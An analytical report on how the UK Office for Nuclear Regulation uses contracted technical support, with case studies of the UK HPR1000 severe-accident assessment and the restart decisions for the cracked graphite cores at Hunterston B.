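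No contract transfers ONR's legal powers, so its inspectors still make the decisions. This is a useful protection only if the inspector understands the contractor's report well enough to reject it, because an inspector who simply repeats the contractor's conclusion has in practice let the contractor decide.

### The framework from November 2026

ONR opened the competition for a new framework on 30 April 2026, and sixteen companies submitted valid bids. On 13 October it announced nine winners. It planned to sign the contracts by 30 October and start the framework on 1 November. The whole framework is worth £20 million excluding VAT, although the notice lists that sum beside each lot and each winner.

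| Lot | Subjects | Final bidders | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Analysis | Reactor core physics and fault studies, fuel design, probabilistic safety analysis | 7 | Bureau Veritas, ESRC, GRS, Tractebel, TÜV SÜD |
| Civil Engineering & External Hazards | Civil engineering, external hazards | 9 | Arup, ESRC, Mott MacDonald, Tractebel |
| Specialist Engineering | Eleven subjects, including chemistry, structural integrity and human factors | 7 | Bureau Veritas, ESRC, Frazer-Nash, Tractebel, TÜV SÜD |
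| Digital Technology & Cyber Security | Control and instrumentation, cyber security, digital engineering | 9 | ESRC, GRS, LA International, Mott MacDonald, TÜV SÜD |

ONR could appoint up to five suppliers to each lot, but it appointed only four in civil engineering, despite receiving nine bids. All seven prime contractors from 2022 won places again. The newcomers are Bureau Veritas, an inspection and certification company, and LA International, a computer consultancy.

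The separate lot for digital work is new. In 2022 ONR put cyber security and control systems into the same lot as human factors, chemistry and radioactive waste. Six of the 24 contracts in that lot, with 29% of its value, were for cyber security, artificial intelligence or other digital technology. A separate lot lets ONR choose digital specialists who could not bid for the other subjects. LA International bid only for the digital lot, as did two smaller companies that lost.

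The framework runs for three years initially and can last up to eight. ONR may reopen it after the third and sixth years. An existing supplier can then keep its place, leave or submit a new bid, but a newcomer with a higher score may replace it. The 2018 and 2022 frameworks each ran for four years with the same main contractors, so the new terms let ONR bring in new suppliers sooner.

If the £20 million covers all eight years, it comes to £2.5 million a year, compared with £4.5 million a year in the 2022 estimate. ONR awarded about £2.3 million a year under the 2022 framework, so the new figure looks more realistic. However, a single large design assessment could use up a good part of the money, as the HPR1000 assessment did.

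ONR must hold a mini-competition for any contract above £150,000, which concentrates its effort on the largest contracts. Twelve of the 40 contracts in the 2022 framework were above that level, and they accounted for about two-thirds of the value. ONR could have placed the other 28 by a quicker method.

### Suppliers that also work for the industry

Most of ONR's suppliers can also work for the companies it regulates. ONR might therefore hire a consultancy to review the consultancy's own earlier work, or to criticise a licensee from which it hopes to win its next contract. ONR is also a fairly small customer. Mott MacDonald's three contracts under the 2022 framework were worth less than half a million pounds over three years, and a company that builds power stations may be worth much more to the consultancy.

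Reactor designers also pay for the outside checking of their designs through ONR's charges. ONR chooses the contractor, writes the specification and receives the report, so the designer cannot use that contract to reward a favourable answer, though it can still offer the contractor other work.

ONR (2020) explained its conflict-of-interest rules in reply to questions from a forum of non-governmental organisations. Every supplier on the 2018 framework had to sign a protocol and declare any actual or potential conflict each time it bid for a job. If a supplier declared a potential conflict, an ONR panel decided whether the work could go ahead.

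The panel could require the supplier to use different staff, do the work at a separate office or keep the files on a separate computer system. The supplier had to promise these measures in writing, and ONR could audit them and end the contract if the supplier broke its promise. In the pump example, if the consultancy ONR wanted had also advised the licensee on maintenance, ONR might insist on analysts from another office with no access to the maintenance team's files. That would stop information passing between the teams, but both would still work for a company that profits from the licensee's business.

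ONR said it had never declined a contractor because of a conflict of interest, which it credited to its system of self-declaration and governance. It said suppliers had sometimes chosen not to bid because of conflicts, but it could not say how often, because suppliers do not have to explain why they have not bid. This record is consistent with a system that works well, since ONR does not need to refuse a supplier that withdraws, but also with one in which suppliers fail to declare some conflicts and nobody notices. ONR reserves the right to challenge a declaration, and the number of times it has done so would be better evidence, but it did not give that number.

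A supplier's conflict of interest matters more when ONR has few other suppliers to choose from. In 2022 only three companies bid for the reactor physics and fault studies lot, and all three won places. The civil engineering lot also had three bidders for three places. Five companies bid for specialist engineering, but ONR rejected two, Leonardo UK and Nuclear Transport Solutions, at the first stage. In all three lots, every company that reached the final stage won a place, so the marks for quality and price did not decide who got one.

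Suppose ONR wanted a check on a reactor's fault analysis, but ESRC had helped write the analysis and Tractebel was bidding for the designer's next contract. GRS would be the only supplier left without a conflict of interest. ONR would have no second proposal to compare with GRS's, and if GRS were busy, ONR would have to wait, look outside the framework or accept a supplier with a conflict. ONR can make up for some of this with its own knowledge, since an experienced fault analyst can tell whether a method and a price are reasonable without a rival bid.

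Having few bidders does not seem to have made the work more expensive, since the average rates in that lot hardly changed between 2018 and 2022. It may have affected the choice of methods more than the price. Eight companies bid for the equivalent lot in 2018, including Westinghouse, which designs reactors and makes fuel. Westinghouse lost at the final stage, apparently not because of a conflict of interest, since ONR said it had not refused anyone on those grounds. Even so, its bid shows that a larger field can include companies with stronger commercial interests in the outcome.

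The 2026 competition eased the shortage. Fault analysis drew seven final bidders, and five of them won. In the example above, ONR could now also turn to Bureau Veritas or TÜV SÜD.

GRS is a non-profit body that works mainly for public authorities in Germany, so it probably depends less on British licensees and designers than a British consultancy does. Hiring GRS also lets ONR use Germany's computer models and experience without paying to maintain its own technical support organisation. GRS ran the independent calculations for the HPR1000 and the Rolls-Royce design.

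A foreign supplier can still have conflicts of interest. GRS was a member of TÜV SÜD's alliance in the 2018 framework, so it had commercial partners in the British market. ONR therefore needs declarations that cover a supplier's partners and subcontractors as well as the supplier itself. GRS also has an interest in winning the next contract, and a contractor in that position may hesitate to tell a regulator that it asked a poor question.

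ONR has also come to rely heavily on GRS, which won more than 85% of the value of fault studies work in both the 2018 and 2022 frameworks. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 and may not support the same range of reactor expertise indefinitely. From November GRS has four rivals in its lot and must compete with them for any job above £150,000. For the largest jobs, though, a rival would need a model of the whole reactor and people who know how to use it, and it may not think one ONR contract justifies the investment.

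## Assessing a new reactor design with contracted calculations

Most of the money ONR committed in the early years of its 2018 framework went on one reactor design, the UK HPR1000. ONR assessed it through a Generic Design Assessment (GDA), a staged review done before anyone applies to build the design at a particular site. In one part of the GDA, a contractor's calculation appeared to show that the reactor's last line of defence would fail. ONR's inspector had to work out whether the fault was in the design or in the calculation.

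### How a design assessment works

ONR and the Environment Agency, the environmental regulator for England, developed GDA in 2006 so that designers could learn what changes the regulators wanted before anyone committed money to construction. The process is voluntary, though the government expects designers to follow it. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, but the operator still needs a site licence and ONR's permission for the work at its site before building can start.

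ONR had already accepted the UK EPR design in 2012, and the AP1000 and Hitachi-GE's boiling water reactor designs in 2017. The UK HPR1000 is a 1,180-megawatt pressurised water reactor by the Chinese company CGN, which was building the original version at Fangchenggang in China. CGN and EDF put the British version forward through a joint company, called the vendor here, and proposed building it at Bradwell-on-Sea in Essex.

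In January 2017 the government asked ONR to begin. ONR examined the vendor's main claims in Step 2, the arguments for those claims in Step 3 and the supporting evidence in Step 4. A vendor might claim that the reactor vessel would hold a melted core, argue that water outside the vessel would carry away the heat, and offer calculations and laboratory tests as evidence. ONR started Step 3 in November 2018 and Step 4 in February 2020. It issued the confirmation on 7 February 2022, according to the UK HPR1000 project's website, about five years after the request.

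Step 4 alone took 23 months and involved more than 40 specialist inspectors, according to ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022). The vendor sent over 3,400 submissions in that time, about 85 for each inspector, so the inspectors assessed a sample of them.

During the assessment, ONR sent the vendor 1,681 regulatory queries, which ask for clarification or more information. It also raised 56 regulatory observations, which identify possible shortfalls that need new work. The vendor made 95 changes to the design. ONR found no fundamental shortfall, but it left 243 "assessment findings" for a future licensee to resolve during detailed design or at a particular site. Much work therefore remains after a design has passed, partly because some questions cannot be answered without a site.

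ONR placed 26 technical support contracts during the UK HPR1000 assessment, worth about £9.3 million, or an average of roughly £360,000 each. ONR charges the companies behind a design for this work and for its inspectors' time. If 40 inspectors had spent the whole of Step 4 on the assessment, they would have cost about £8.9 million at ONR's average staff cost in 2025/26. That estimate leaves out overheads and the earlier steps, and some inspectors probably worked on other projects. Even so, contractors must have accounted for a much larger share of the cost of this assessment than the 3.5% they made up of ONR's total operating expenditure in 2025/26.

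### What the vendor claimed about a melted core

A severe accident is a very unlikely event in which the main safety systems fail and the fuel melts. The molten fuel and steel would fall to the bottom of the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel container around the core. If this melt broke through the vessel, it could cause a steam explosion in any water below, or erode the concrete base of the building. Either could release a large amount of radioactive material.

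The vendor planned to prevent this by flooding the pit around the vessel, so that water would cool the wall from outside and the melt would stay in, a strategy called in-vessel retention. It works only while water touches the steel. If the heat passing through each square metre of wall exceeds a limit called the critical heat flux, a film of steam covers the surface and removes heat far less well than water does. The wall then heats up quickly, and analysts assume that it fails.

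The vendor therefore had to show that the heat flux stayed below the critical value everywhere on the lower part of the vessel. It measured the critical value in tests at the REVECT-II facility. It then simulated five accidents with ASTEC, a French computer code that models an accident from the first failure to the behaviour of the melt. To support these simulations, the vendor used a code called MOPOL to try 10,000 random combinations of conditions, and a structural code to check that the thinned wall could still carry its load.

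The inspector examined three of the five accidents, including the fastest and the slowest. ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Severe Accident Analysis for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) gives these results from the vendor's ASTEC calculations:

| Accident | Time until the melt reaches the bottom of the vessel | Peak heat flux (kW per m²) | Margin below the critical value near the peak (kW per m²) | Thinnest remaining wall |
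|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large break in a cooling pipe | 71 minutes | 905 | 400–500 | 4.15 cm |
| Medium break | 91 minutes | 886 | 400–500 | 4.15 cm |
| Loss of mains and emergency power | 332 minutes | 739 | 600–650 | 4.96 cm |

In the large break, the critical value near the peak was therefore about 1,300 to 1,400 kW per square metre.

The large break also left the operators little time. The signal to flood the pit would come after about six minutes. The vendor allowed 30 minutes for the operators to respond and about 30 more for the pit to fill, and calculated that the melt would arrive 130 seconds after that. The inspector thought this margin was very small. The vendor changed the design so that operators could open all the flooding valves from the control room.

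### The calculations ONR commissioned

The inspector used two contractors from the framework. Tractebel gave ONR's inspectors an introductory course on ASTEC and reviewed the vendor's evidence that its codes were reliable. GRS made an independent calculation of in-vessel retention, which ONR could not do itself because it lacked the necessary analysis techniques. Separately, a colleague assessing the reactor's chemistry commissioned the National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL), a British research organisation, to review the same subject.

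During its earlier assessment of the UK EPR, ONR had also commissioned a model of that reactor's cooling, using another code, ATHLET. It later cited this work when seeking outside help with the safety case for Hinkley Point C.

GRS used its own set of codes, AC2, instead of the vendor's ASTEC. A second team using ASTEC could have caught mistakes in the vendor's inputs, but might have reproduced any error in the code itself. When different codes give different answers, though, someone has to find out which of the many modelling differences is responsible.

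GRS and the vendor calculated similar sequences of events up to the point where the core began to break up, and similar times to fill the pit. For the large break, GRS found that the pit would be only partly full when the melt arrived, but that the water already there would remove enough heat until the pit filled. This eased the inspector's concern about the 130 seconds.

The two calculations disagreed about the most important number, the peak heat flux. GRS calculated about 1,600 kW per square metre, above the critical value. If that was right, the wall would overheat and the vendor's claim would fail.

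### Why the answers differed

The main reason was the amount of molten steel. Steel from the vessel's internal structures is lighter than molten fuel, so it tends to float on top of the fuel and pass heat sideways into the wall. Less molten steel makes the accident more dangerous because the same heat passes through a smaller area of wall. Suppose the steel layer passes 10 megawatts of heat into the wall of a vessel with a radius of 2 metres. A layer 1 metre deep touches about 12.6 square metres of wall (2π × 2 × 1), which gives a heat flux of about 800 kW per square metre. Half as much steel would touch half the area, and the flux would double to about 1,600 kW per square metre.

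GRS's calculation had 20–30% less molten steel than the vendor's. AC2 could not model the melting of some internal parts, such as the core barrel, a steel cylinder around the core. As a test, GRS added 20 tonnes of steel to the melt, and the peak heat flux fell below 1,000 kW per square metre. GRS concluded that the flux would probably stay below the critical value if the extra steel melted, and advised the inspector to ask the vendor for evidence that the steel would melt.

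The inspector queried the vendor, which replied that the core barrel sat low in this design, that the melt would submerge a thick steel plate beneath the core, and that the thin structures around the core would melt quickly. At least some of these structures had to melt before the fuel could escape sideways. The inspector found the vendor's reasons compelling.

The inspector also had to deal with three other differences:

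| Subject | Vendor, using ASTEC | GRS, using AC2 | Why the inspector accepted the vendor's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the melt | Sideways out of the core, then down | Straight down | GRS used other methods to check and found the sideways path more likely |
| Temperature of the melt | About 500°C lower | Higher | ASTEC's developer, IRSN, recommended the vendor's settings, and Tractebel thought the advice sensible |
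| Heat produced inside the steel layer | None | 10% of the total | The vendor still found a significant margin with more than 20% |

These differences probably also contributed to the gap. If the flux rose in inverse proportion to the layer's thickness, 20–30% less steel would raise the vendor's figure of 905 to between 1,130 and 1,290, well short of 1,600. The real relationship is more complicated, but the missing steel may not explain the whole gap.

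The inspector concluded that ASTEC modelled the melting of the steel more realistically and that the cooling system was adequate for the accidents examined. The vendor's tests of its own assumptions supported this, though not in every case. When the vendor varied the most uncertain inputs, the heat flux briefly exceeded the critical value in one case. The vessel failed in one case, where all the heat-producing material fell to the bottom. Tractebel and NNL both judged that case very unlikely.

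The inspector was less satisfied with the vendor's 10,000 random combinations. In all of them, the vendor assumed that the main steel structures and all the fuel would melt, which could underestimate the heat flux. Tractebel and NNL made similar criticisms. The inspector recorded a minor shortfall but accepted the case, because the vendor relied mainly on ASTEC and had done further calculations that addressed the concern.

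### Whether the contractor decided the point

ONR wrote specifications for its contractors' work on this design. One was for a review of the vendor's computer codes, to establish whether each code was suitable for this reactor and how well the vendor had validated it, so that ONR could judge the results. *Technical Support*, a work order for civil engineering, required the contractor to report shortfalls in the safety case and comment on their significance. Under the work order for external hazards, the contractor proposed how to do the review and then supported ONR's own assessor.

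The inspector responsible for severe accidents directed and closely supervised GRS and Tractebel, and used their reports in writing the assessment, which recommended accepting the design on this topic. ONR then combined the recommendations from all the disciplines into a project report and issued the confirmation. The inspector stated that the judgement on the safety case was made "exclusively by ONR".

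The outcome supports that statement. GRS's main result went against the vendor, but the inspector did not treat it as decisive. The inspector compared the assumptions behind the two calculations, put the contractor's questions to the vendor and used a second contractor's review to check one of the answers. This is close to what the IAEA expects of an intelligent customer.

The inspector also found problems without relying on GRS's calculation. The vendor's check of the wall's strength assumed that the vessel contained no water, but after an accident operators might pour water onto the melt, which would add weight and could cause a surge of steam pressure. One of the inspector's four findings on severe accidents requires the future licensee to work out whether this could break the vessel.

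In another part of the assessment, the inspector questioned the vendor's decision to leave the containment sprays out of its hydrogen calculations. Sprays condense steam, so hydrogen makes up a larger share of the remaining gas and may burn more easily. The vendor replied that sprays also mix the gases, and calculated that they made little difference to the hydrogen concentrations. The inspector accepted the omission.

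But ONR could not repeat the calculations it questioned, and it depended on its contractors for much of the technical insight. GRS identified the missing steel as the main cause of the disagreement, ran the test that showed its effect and suggested what to ask the vendor. Tractebel supplied much of the assurance that ASTEC was reliable. The inspector did not assess ASTEC's model of how a falling stream of melt breaks up, and relied partly on the international work to validate the code.

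The weakest step was accepting the vendor's larger mass of steel. The inspector relied on GRS's 20-tonne test and the vendor's written reasons. A new GRS calculation with a better model of the core barrel and the sideways path would have been stronger evidence. But GRS had already tried to adapt AC2 to the sideways path and only partly succeeded, so another run might have needed a different code, with its own differences to explain.

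The case also shows why a regulator should examine agreement as carefully as disagreement. Everyone had to look at how much steel would melt because the calculations gave such different results, 905 and 1,600. If GRS had made the same assumptions as the vendor and calculated 900, the inspector would have had less reason to ask about the steel, but the evidence that it would melt would have been no better.

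### Sharing assessments with other regulators

Another regulator's work can sometimes replace a contracted calculation. The UK HPR1000 seemed a good candidate, since China was already building the original version. ONR's (2022) assessment of less extreme faults in the design reports that the fault studies inspector asked the Chinese regulator about the vendor's computer codes. The Chinese regulator had not finished reviewing the codes used in the British safety case. It could only offer assurance that calculations for the Chinese plant, made with other codes, had given acceptable results.

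The inspector took this into account but also used a contractor's independent ATHLET calculations to check important faults. The Chinese regulator's assurance was useful evidence about the reactor, but it could not show whether the calculations in the British safety case were right.

ONR also worked with the regulators of China, Argentina and South Africa in an international group on the HPR1000. The group compared what each country expected of severe accident analysis and hydrogen control. The severe accident inspector found the comparison useful, particularly on methods for demonstrating in-vessel retention, but the group's reports set out common expectations and included no independent calculation like GRS's.

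ONR has since reduced GDA from four steps to three, so Step 3 is now the detailed final stage. In 2025/26 ONR continued Step 3 for the Rolls-Royce SMR and completed Step 2 for two other small reactors, GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 and Holtec's SMR-300. Its income from design assessments that year was £18.1 million.

ONR is working with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission on a common approach to assessing small and advanced reactors. Through the Atlantic Partnership, it also works with the NRC and European partners to avoid repeating work on designs another country has already reviewed.

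So far ONR has still needed contractors despite this cooperation, and it has placed contracts for work on all three small reactors. Rolls-Royce's design is British, so there is no home regulator abroad whose assessment ONR could wait for. Sharing should help more with American designs, if the British version is close enough to the one the other regulator examined.

Replacing contracted calculations would also save a fairly small part of the bill. ONR spent £3.6 million on technical support for all its work in 2025/26, so if its charges matched its costs, contractors accounted for at most about a fifth of the £18.1 million. Designers would save more if ONR could rely on other regulators' conclusions and use less of its inspectors' time on each design. That is harder to arrange than sharing a calculation, because British law requires ONR to ask whether a designer could reasonably do more to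 reduce the risk, and an American or Canadian conclusion that a reactor meets national requirements does not answer that question.

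## Cracked graphite at Hunterston B and the use of outside advisers

ONR had no foreign regulator to consult when it had to judge whether the cracked reactors at Hunterston B, in North Ayrshire, could run again. The station had two advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs), and according to ONR's *Graphite core of AGRs*, Britain has the only power reactors in the world with a graphite core cooled by carbon dioxide. In March 2018 the operator, EDF, found more cracks in Reactor 3 than it had expected, and the reactor stayed shut for 29 months. Few people outside EDF knew how such a core would behave, and many of the specialists had worked for the company.

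### What the graphite does

Each reactor contained about 3,000 graphite fuel bricks, 82.5 centimetres high and 46 centimetres across. The bricks stood in columns, and the holes through them lined up to form channels for the fuel. Other bricks between the columns held the control rods, which absorb neutrons and shut the reactor down. Graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going, and absorbs heat, so temperatures change slowly.

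Keys locked each brick to its neighbours by fitting into slots called keyways. Radiation makes graphite shrink, and late in a reactor's life the resulting stress concentrates at the keyways. A crack can start there and split the brick from top to bottom, which engineers call keyway root cracking.

A brick with a single crack that has opened by less than 6 millimetres behaves much like an intact one. Wider cracks, or bricks broken into several pieces, can let the channels bend. Fuel might then stick during refuelling, cooling gas might leak away from the fuel, or a control rod might fail to go in.

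The worst case is an earthquake, because the shaking could break keys in an already loose core just when the operators need to shut the reactor down. EDF had to show that the control rods would still go in during an earthquake of a severity expected only once in 10,000 years. Of the 81 rods, 12 had extra joints so that they could enter a bent channel. Those 12 could shut down the reactor on their own, and a nitrogen system could keep it shut down. EDF presented both as backups, and its safety case relied on all the rods going in.

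### What EDF found in 2018

The first keyway root crack at Hunterston B appeared in Reactor 4 in August 2014, in one of a few bricks that EDF already expected to shrink quickly. Ordinary bricks began to crack in Reactor 3 in October 2015. EDF's safety case showed that the core could tolerate 700 cracked bricks, and EDF committed to staying below 350.

EDF could inspect only some of the channels, so it estimated the total number of cracked bricks with a statistical model called CrackSim. In October 2018, it found 18 bricks with a single crack in 23 channels chosen to represent Reactor 4. Scaling that up to all 308 fuel channels gives about 240. EDF reported 319 because it gave an upper limit, which it was 99.9% confident the core did not exceed. That confidence depends on the model including every important way bricks crack.

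Before the March 2018 inspection of Reactor 3, EDF decided that it would need a new safety case if it found more than 13 newly cracked bricks. It inspected 28 channels and found 25 such bricks. Fourteen had cracked at their keyways in the usual way, but those cracks had opened and split the other 11, which were neighbouring bricks. CrackSim had not allowed for this much splitting. EDF then inspected 38 more channels close to known cracks and found another 70 cracked bricks. It estimated that the whole reactor had up to 505 cracked bricks, well above the limit of 350.

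EDF said in its *Hunterston B Update* (May 2018) that cracks were appearing slightly faster than it had modelled. ONR's graphite inspector later wrote that EDF had "significantly under predicted" the number of cracks.

The inspections also showed that some bricks might split into three or more pieces, and that small lumps of graphite were breaking off. The existing safety case did not explicitly cover either problem. A lump could restrict the flow of gas to the fuel, so ONR told EDF to deal with this debris before any restart.

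### The safety case for Reactor 4

Reactor 4 was about nine months behind Reactor 3 in age, and its estimated 319 cracked bricks were within the lower limit of 350. The number would soon have exceeded that, so EDF asked to run the reactor for only four months and to raise the lower limit to 700 and the upper one from 700 to 1,331, about three-quarters of the bricks in the central part of the core.

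EDF's best evidence about Reactor 4 came from Reactor 3, where it had inspected about three times as many channels as usual. At the end of the four months Reactor 4 would still be younger than Reactor 3 had been when it stopped, so EDF had already seen in Reactor 3 roughly what to expect. The comparison was imperfect because Reactor 4 had more of the bricks that shrink quickly. EDF predicted that Reactor 4 would have fewer cracked bricks in total than Reactor 3, at most 467, but slightly more with two or more cracks.

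ONR specialists in graphite, fault studies, civil engineering and external hazards assessed the case. ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019), by the graphite inspector, shows how much depended on the earthquake calculations. EDF expressed the bending of a channel as a fraction of the bending at which a control rod would no longer fit, so a channel at 0.5 could bend twice as far before reaching that point. In normal operation the values for control rod channels were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

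The inspector had already told EDF that to get higher limits, it had to model more realistically what happens when keys break during an earthquake. When EDF did so, the results got worse, and some values rose above 1, the highest to 1.54. The inspector accepted EDF's argument that two of these values came from an artificial symmetry in its model, but this did not explain the 1.54.

EDF instead revised its model of the concrete vessel that carries shaking from the ground to the core, because it believed the old version exaggerated the motion. With less shaking, a core with a similar amount of cracking gave a value of only 0.22. The graphite inspector recognised that EDF could show safety in an earthquake only with the new vessel model, so a civil engineering inspector assessed that model separately. The civil engineering inspector was satisfied, but asked the graphite inspector to check the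 effect of a more severe estimate of the shaking.

The graphite inspector also found that none of EDF's new earthquake calculations included bricks with cracks more than 12 millimetres wide, although EDF claimed that the core could tolerate 200 of them. EDF had to run ten more calculations with 18-millimetre cracks, one of which predicted that a single important key would fail. The inspector accepted EDF's claim but rated the original submission amber because of its shortfalls.

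The worst bending hardly changed as the number of cracked bricks rose, because it depended mainly on where the cracks were. In one of 64 simulated arrangements, a cluster of four badly cracked bricks around one control rod channel produced a value of 0.4, and would have done so even if every other brick had been intact. The inspector therefore called the upper limit on cracked bricks "potentially misleading" as a measure of safety margin. A core with 700 cracked bricks is not necessarily twice as safe as one with 1,400. It was more reassuring that even the worst arrangement in normal operation left room for the bending to more than double.

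EDF also had to meet the ALARP test. It argued that months of lost generation and the cost of waiting for laboratory tests on bricks in several pieces would be grossly disproportionate to the small reduction in risk. The inspector gave more weight to the jointed rods and the nitrogen system, which EDF had already installed.

### Where the outside advice came from

ONR had been building up its own sources of advice on graphite for years. In 2004 it formed the Graphite Technical Advisory Committee, a standing group of senior academics and other internationally recognised specialists. It also funded research contracts with the University of Manchester on models of how graphite behaves, the University of Birmingham on materials testing, and HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL) on statistics.

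None of the three was a main contractor on ONR's 2018 framework. ONR arranged the graphite work as research, and the projects could last long enough for academics to build models and test samples before a licensee submitted a particular safety case. ONR's account of these contracts does not give their value, but they were probably small, because all its research has recently cost only about £3 million a year.

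ONR had a practical reason to look beyond its framework for advice, because two of the four main contractors in the lot that would have covered graphite, Frazer-Nash and Atkins, would probably have had to declare a conflict of interest. The Dutch nuclear research company NRG (2020) reports that EDF commissioned it to irradiate graphite samples in a test reactor, with analysis by Frazer-Nash and Atkins. Frazer-Nash had also assessed the Hunterston B cores for EDF.

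The advisers changed what EDF had to show. In its 2019 case, EDF assumed that an intact brick could not quickly split into three or more pieces. But one Reactor 3 brick with no cracks in 2017 had two full-height cracks and three partial ones a year later. A group from the advisory committee thought rapid splitting was very unlikely but that EDF could not rule it out. EDF then repeated its predictions with this kind of cracking included, and the limits it proposed were still higher than the numbers it predicted.

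HSL's statisticians found EDF's use of the Reactor 3 inspections reasonable and found no significant difference between the rates at which ordinary bricks cracked in the two reactors. They warned that the 99.9% figure might not cover all the uncertainty about bricks with several cracks, because EDF had seen so few of them. Their own forecast of how far cracks would open was slightly more pessimistic than EDF's. The graphite inspector used this advice to decide which of EDF's assumptions needed testing, and wrote the conclusions personally.

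### The restart decisions

ONR made four decisions between August 2019 and April 2021. It limited each permission by burn-up, the total heat the core has produced, measured in terawatt-days (TWd). A year at 80% power added slightly less than 0.5 TWd.

| Decision | Reactor | Permitted burn-up | Approximate running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 4 | 16.025 TWd | 4 months |
| August 2020 | 3 | 16.425 TWd | 6 months |
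| September 2020 | 4 | 16.25 TWd | 6 months |
| April 2021 | 3 and 4 | 16.7 and 16.52 TWd | 6 months each |

ONR's *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019) announced the first permission. ONR was satisfied that the operators could shut the reactor down in all foreseeable circumstances, including a major earthquake, but described its longer-term condition as uncertain. The graphite inspector wanted EDF to improve its evidence on debris and its modelling of bricks that had broken into several pieces before asking for more operating time. EDF inspected Reactor 4 again in early 2020, and the results matched its predictions.

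Reactor 3 was a harder case because no other AGR had cracked as much, so EDF could not learn from a core in a worse state. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), which records the decision of 27 August, compares EDF's predictions with the level of damage it had tested:

| Type of brick | Predicted after six months | Level EDF had tested |
|---|---|---|
| All cracked bricks | 781 | 1,331 |
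| One crack, open 6–12 mm | 109 | 831 |
| One crack, open more than 12 mm | 22 | 200 |
| Two or more cracks | 49 | 300 |

The 781 was above the lower limit of 700 that EDF had set for Reactor 4 a year earlier, but EDF no longer set one. ONR accepted this because most of the cracks would be narrow and the more serious types were well below the tested level. ONR's outside advisers had also made their own prediction of the cracking, which agreed well with EDF's.

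The earthquake calculations had changed again. EDF had found that the building would rock as well as slide, and that the keys joining each brick to those above and below might be up to 45% weaker than it had assumed. It estimated that a severe earthquake could crack up to 100 more bricks in two or more places. Added to the predicted 49, that made about 150, or half the tested level of 300. The graphite inspector thought the 100 was probably too high, but saw no margin beyond the tested level and concluded that EDF's method was "approaching its limit of viability".

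ONR announced that permission in August (ONR, 2020) and the next one, for Reactor 4, in September (ONR, 2020). The main reason it gave both times was that the cracks would not stop the control rods, the fuel or the cooling gas from moving as they should. According to World Nuclear News' *Hunterston B cleared for six months of operation*, the April 2021 permission covered the station's last period of operation before EDF removed the fuel. It allowed Reactor 3 to run to 16.7 TWd, the same maximum as in the safety case EDF was using before the 2018 inspection.

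By then EDF had decided to close the station. Nuclear Engineering International reported EDF's August 2020 announcement that decommissioning would begin by January 2022, the month Hunterston B stopped generating. Together, the permissions since 2018 had allowed Reactor 3 to run for about a year and Reactor 4 for about 16 months. ONR was still assessing the site in July 2025, when it completed *Hunterston B Power Station Post Defuelling Safety Case* (2025).

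### The case against restarting

Local campaigners and some independent engineers opposed the restarts. Much of their technical case can be made from ONR's own reports. EDF had underestimated the cracking in Reactor 3 and then asked for higher limits. In 2020 ONR accepted more cracked bricks in Reactor 3 than the 700 that had been the outer limit of proven tolerance in 2018. To people living near the station, it could easily look as if EDF was raising the limit to match the cracking.

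The earthquake margin also appeared only after EDF had changed its model of the building. Nobody could check the margin by inspection, because the equipment could not show the keys that hold neighbouring columns together. EDF normally inspected only about a tenth of the channels, so it could easily have missed the most distorted one. A resident could reasonably ask why anyone should accept these uncertainties for a few more months of electricity from a station about to close.

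Donald Urquhart, then ONR's deputy chief inspector, replied in August 2019 that he had met many interested people and recognised that restarting was "an emotive issue". He said that ONR had a statutory role to examine the evidence objectively and would allow a restart only with clear evidence of safety. In slides from that September, ONR (2019) defended its independence by citing its own graphite inspectors, its outside advisers and several levels of internal review.

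Those assurances concern ONR's conduct, but its assessments partly answer the technical objections. A licensee may legitimately raise a limit if better analysis supports the higher figure, and ONR had pushed EDF to do an analysis that at first gave worse results. In its 2020 safety case, EDF used the more severe estimate of the shaking and still showed that the rods would go in. The objection about the keys is harder to answer. In 2019 EDF found that if the keys were 15% weaker than it thought, none of those that matter most to the control rods would fail. A year later it discovered that a different set of keys might be 45% weaker.

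### Independence in a small field

ONR acknowledges that the technical community around AGR graphite is small. EDF owned the reactors, ran the inspections and paid for important experiments. The National Nuclear Laboratory (now UKNNL) developed measurement techniques with EDF and had also advised ONR on the UK HPR1000. Utility Week put the investment in research with UK universities at £125 million. At its recent rate, ONR would take about 40 years to spend that much on all its research, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere.

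The University of Manchester's *Working with bespoke technology* describes its graphite group's brick calculations for ONR as completely independent of EDF. The group wrote its own software and has its own laboratories, so it could find errors in EDF's methods. However, the group also had a mild reason to hope for results that favoured keeping the reactors running. In its entry for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that rates university research, the university listed up to ten more years of AGR operation among the benefits of the group's work, as well as crediting it with enabling ONR to challenge EDF.

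Shared data was a bigger weakness than shared employers. HSL and EDF both relied on about ten cracks that EDF had measured more than once to forecast how far cracks would open. If those ten had happened to open unusually slowly, both forecasts would have been too low, and their agreement would have wrongly reassured ONR. HSL could catch a mistake in EDF's statistics, but it could not add data from more cracks.

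The short permissions gave better protection against that kind of error. EDF assumed that cracks would open by 3.65 millimetres per TWd. Reactor 4 could add only about 0.135 TWd in its first four months, so a crack would open by about half a millimetre. Even at 12 millimetres per TWd, the fastest rate EDF calculated for a brick with no neighbours to restrain it, the crack would open by only 1.6 millimetres before the next inspection. Short permissions would not have helped with bricks that split suddenly, like the one that went from intact to badly cracked within a year. But an inspection of the reactor had exposed the mistake in 2018, and frequent inspections gave ONR new evidence that no adviser could provide.

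ONR's advisers made their own predictions of how many bricks would crack and how far the cracks would open, but the prediction of whether the control rods would still go in relied on EDF's model of the whole core. In 2019 the graphite inspector wrote that nobody outside EDF had a comparable model. EDF had checked its model against test rigs, but not with bricks in three or more pieces. ONR therefore had less independent evidence on the most important question, whether the rods would go in, than it had for the UK HPR1000, where GRS used its own codes to calculate how the melted core would behave.

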